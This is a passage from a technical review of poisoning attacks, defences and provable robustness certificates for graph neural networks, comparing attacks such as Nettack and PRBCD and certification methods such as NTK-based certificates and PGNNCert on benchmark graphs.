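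The results on these three homophilous graphs supported Nettack's reputation as the strongest targeted attack. Its average rank in poisoning undefended models was 1.65 out of seven over all budgets. But on the heterophilous graphs Chameleon and Squirrel, Nettack was the second-worst attack and FGA was the best. PRBCD was strong against the GCN, which was also its surrogate, but it no longer outperformed FGA when the target had another architecture. On arXiv, the largest graph, only SGA, PRBCD and the naive baseline finished within the 120-hour limit, and SGA did the most damage.

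GNNGuard was the best defence on the homophilous graphs, followed by GRAND. But on Chameleon, GNNGuard removed every edge, so every attack had a misclassification rate of zero. The benchmark only attacks nodes that the model classifies correctly before the attack, so a model that ignores the graph gets a perfect robustness score even if its clean accuracy is low. RUNG, the robust aggregation network from *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation*, did best on the heterophilous graphs. Evasion with one flip changed at most about 3% of its predictions, while poisoning changed between 6% and 21%, depending on the attack.

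GNNGuard's success here does not contradict the earlier results, in which it did little or no better than a GCN under adaptive attacks. Ngo and colleagues deliberately left out attacks designed to get around a particular defence. They did compute PRBCD directly on some defended models and found little difference from using a fixed surrogate, but this is weak evidence of robustness, because a standard gradient attack on SVD-GCN would also have had little effect until someone dealt with the model's unstable gradients.

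### Do transfer attacks still matter?

Knowing that a model resists a transferred attack is still useful, because real attackers seldom know everything about their target. Mujkanovic and colleagues accept that such attacks are relevant to security even though they measure worst-case robustness poorly. Ngo and colleagues argue that a practical test should give neither side access to the other's model. If an owner can keep the defence secret, the damage from transferred flips may be the better estimate of immediate risk.

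An attacker without access to the target can still guess that it has a defence and train a defended surrogate. When Mujkanovic and colleagues applied the flips designed for each model to all the others, the adaptive attack on a model was the strongest against it in 15 of 16 cases. But many defences were vulnerable to flips computed on another defended model, especially ProGNN. Testing a defence only with flips from an ordinary GCN can therefore underestimate even the gray-box risk.

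They published the altered graphs so that developers could use them as a minimum test for new defences. A defence that fails is not robust, but one that passes still needs to be tested with an attack designed for it. SVD-GCN would have passed part of the test if the collection had not included the flips designed for it. Defences against poisoned labels also need attacks designed for them, but *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning* (Bissessur, Bal and Muehlebach, 2026) tests its defence with existing attacks that rely on linear or kernel surrogates.

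### Certificates against poisoned features and labels

A certificate gives a lower bound on robustness. It guarantees that no attack within the budget can change a prediction, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. For poisoning, the proof must cover every model the owner might train, so it has to deal with the inner training problem again.

In the one-weight model, one can replace training with the equation for the trained weight, $w\,(2 + (1-a)^2) = 2 - a$, which leaves a single-level problem. Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, do the same for graph networks using the neural tangent kernel,

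$$Q_{ij} = \mathbb E_{\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta f_i^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta f_j\big].$$

Here $f_i$ is the network's output for node $i$, and the average is over random starting weights. The kernel measures how strongly a training step on node $j$ changes the prediction for node $i$. For a two-layer SGC, it is $2\,z_i^{\top}z_j$, where $z_i$ is node $i$'s row of $\hat A^2X$.

When a network is infinitely wide, this kernel fully describes how it trains. With two classes, labels $y_i = \pm 1$ and a suitable loss, training gives the same predictions as a support vector machine, a classifier whose output for node $t$ is

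$$p_t = \sum_{i \in V_L} y_i\,\alpha_i\,Q_{ti}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha_i \le C.$$

The sign of $p_t$ is the predicted class, and $C$ is a constant that the owner chooses. Training finds the coefficients $\alpha_i$, and simple conditions determine whether they are optimal. The coefficient is 0 for a node that the model classifies correctly and outside the margin, $C$ for one that it misclassifies or places inside the margin, and between 0 and $C$ for one exactly on the margin. Binary variables record which case applies to each labelled node. The result is a mixed-integer linear programme, for which good solvers exist. The prediction is safe if the worst value of $p_t$ over all allowed changes has the same sign as the original value.

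This certificate covers changes to node features, including backdoor attacks, in which the attacker also alters the test node's features. These changes affect the kernel, and Gosch and colleagues use only upper and lower limits for each of its entries, so the guarantee is valid but can understate the model's robustness. The gap between the guarantee and the best attack they found was small for small changes and wider for large ones.

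*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch et al., 2024) applies the same approach to changed labels. Label changes do not affect the kernel, so the programme needs no such relaxation and finds the exact worst case for an infinitely wide network. For networks of finite width, both certificates hold with a probability that approaches one as the layers get wider.

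Sabanayagam and colleagues also distinguish between certifying nodes one at a time and certifying them together. Certifying each node against the label flips that are worst for it is equivalent to letting the attacker poison the data differently for every node, but a real attacker must choose one set of flips. On the two largest classes of Cora-ML, with 20 labelled nodes, no node could be certified individually against four flips. Yet under any single set of four flips, more than 40% of the tested predictions would stay the same for all the graph networks they plotted.

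The number of labels limits both methods more than the number of nodes does, because each labelled node adds two or three binary variables. The largest graph in the 2024 feature study's two-class experiments had about 4,700 nodes but only 20 labels. Sabanayagam and colleagues say the label certificate is practical only for graphs up to the size of Cora-ML or Citeseer. Neither method covers edge flips, which change the averaging matrix and therefore many kernel entries at once.

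### Certificates against edge flips

The available certificates against edge flips avoid the inner problem by dividing up the data. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes PGNNCert, which uses a fixed rule to assign every edge to one of, say, 50 subgraphs. The owner trains a separate network on each subgraph, and the networks vote on the prediction. Flipping an edge changes only one subgraph, so it can change only one vote. If 38 networks vote for one class and 10 for the runner-up, each flip can reduce the lead of 28 by at most two, and the prediction survives any 13 flips. The proof works for every kind of network because it doesn't depend on how a network reacts to its altered subgraph.

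With 50 subgraphs, the guarantee can cover at most 25 flips. The vote also lowered clean accuracy on Cora-ML to 68%, from 73% for an ordinary GCN. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, consider these guarantees against edge flips vacuous, because the certified accuracy is lower than the accuracy of a plain network that ignores the edges and so withstands any number of flips. Part of the problem is that dividing Cora-ML's edges among 50 networks leaves each with about 160 edges for 2,810 nodes, so most nodes have no neighbours.

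Li and colleagues also attacked a second version of their model, which has 60 subgraphs and assigns edges by node, so an edge flip can change two votes. A guarantee for 25 changed votes therefore covers 12 flips, and the certified accuracy on Cora-ML was 58.8%. Metattack made 20 changes without lowering accuracy from its clean value of 67.5%, and 40 changes lowered it only to 66.1%. The worst-case accuracy for 12 flips is therefore between 58.8% and 67.5%. The attack did not narrow this range, since clean accuracy is always an upper bound.

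Gosch and colleagues add synthetic edges to the subgraphs to make them more useful. For each subgraph, they train a first network, connect the nodes that it most confidently assigns to the same class, and train a second network on the result. The synthetic edges depend only on that subgraph, so one flip still changes only one vote. This let them divide Cora-ML and Pubmed into 800 subgraphs and certify accuracies above that of the plain network for a range of budgets. A similar procedure with synthetic labels certifies against label poisoning and works on graphs as large as arXiv.

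Even if all 800 networks agreed about a node, the guarantee would cover at most about 400 flips, or 5% of Cora-ML's edges. Generating the synthetic edges takes too much time and memory for arXiv, and the method relies on neighbours usually belonging to the same class. It certifies only the vote of the 800 networks, so it gives no guarantee for a single GCN.
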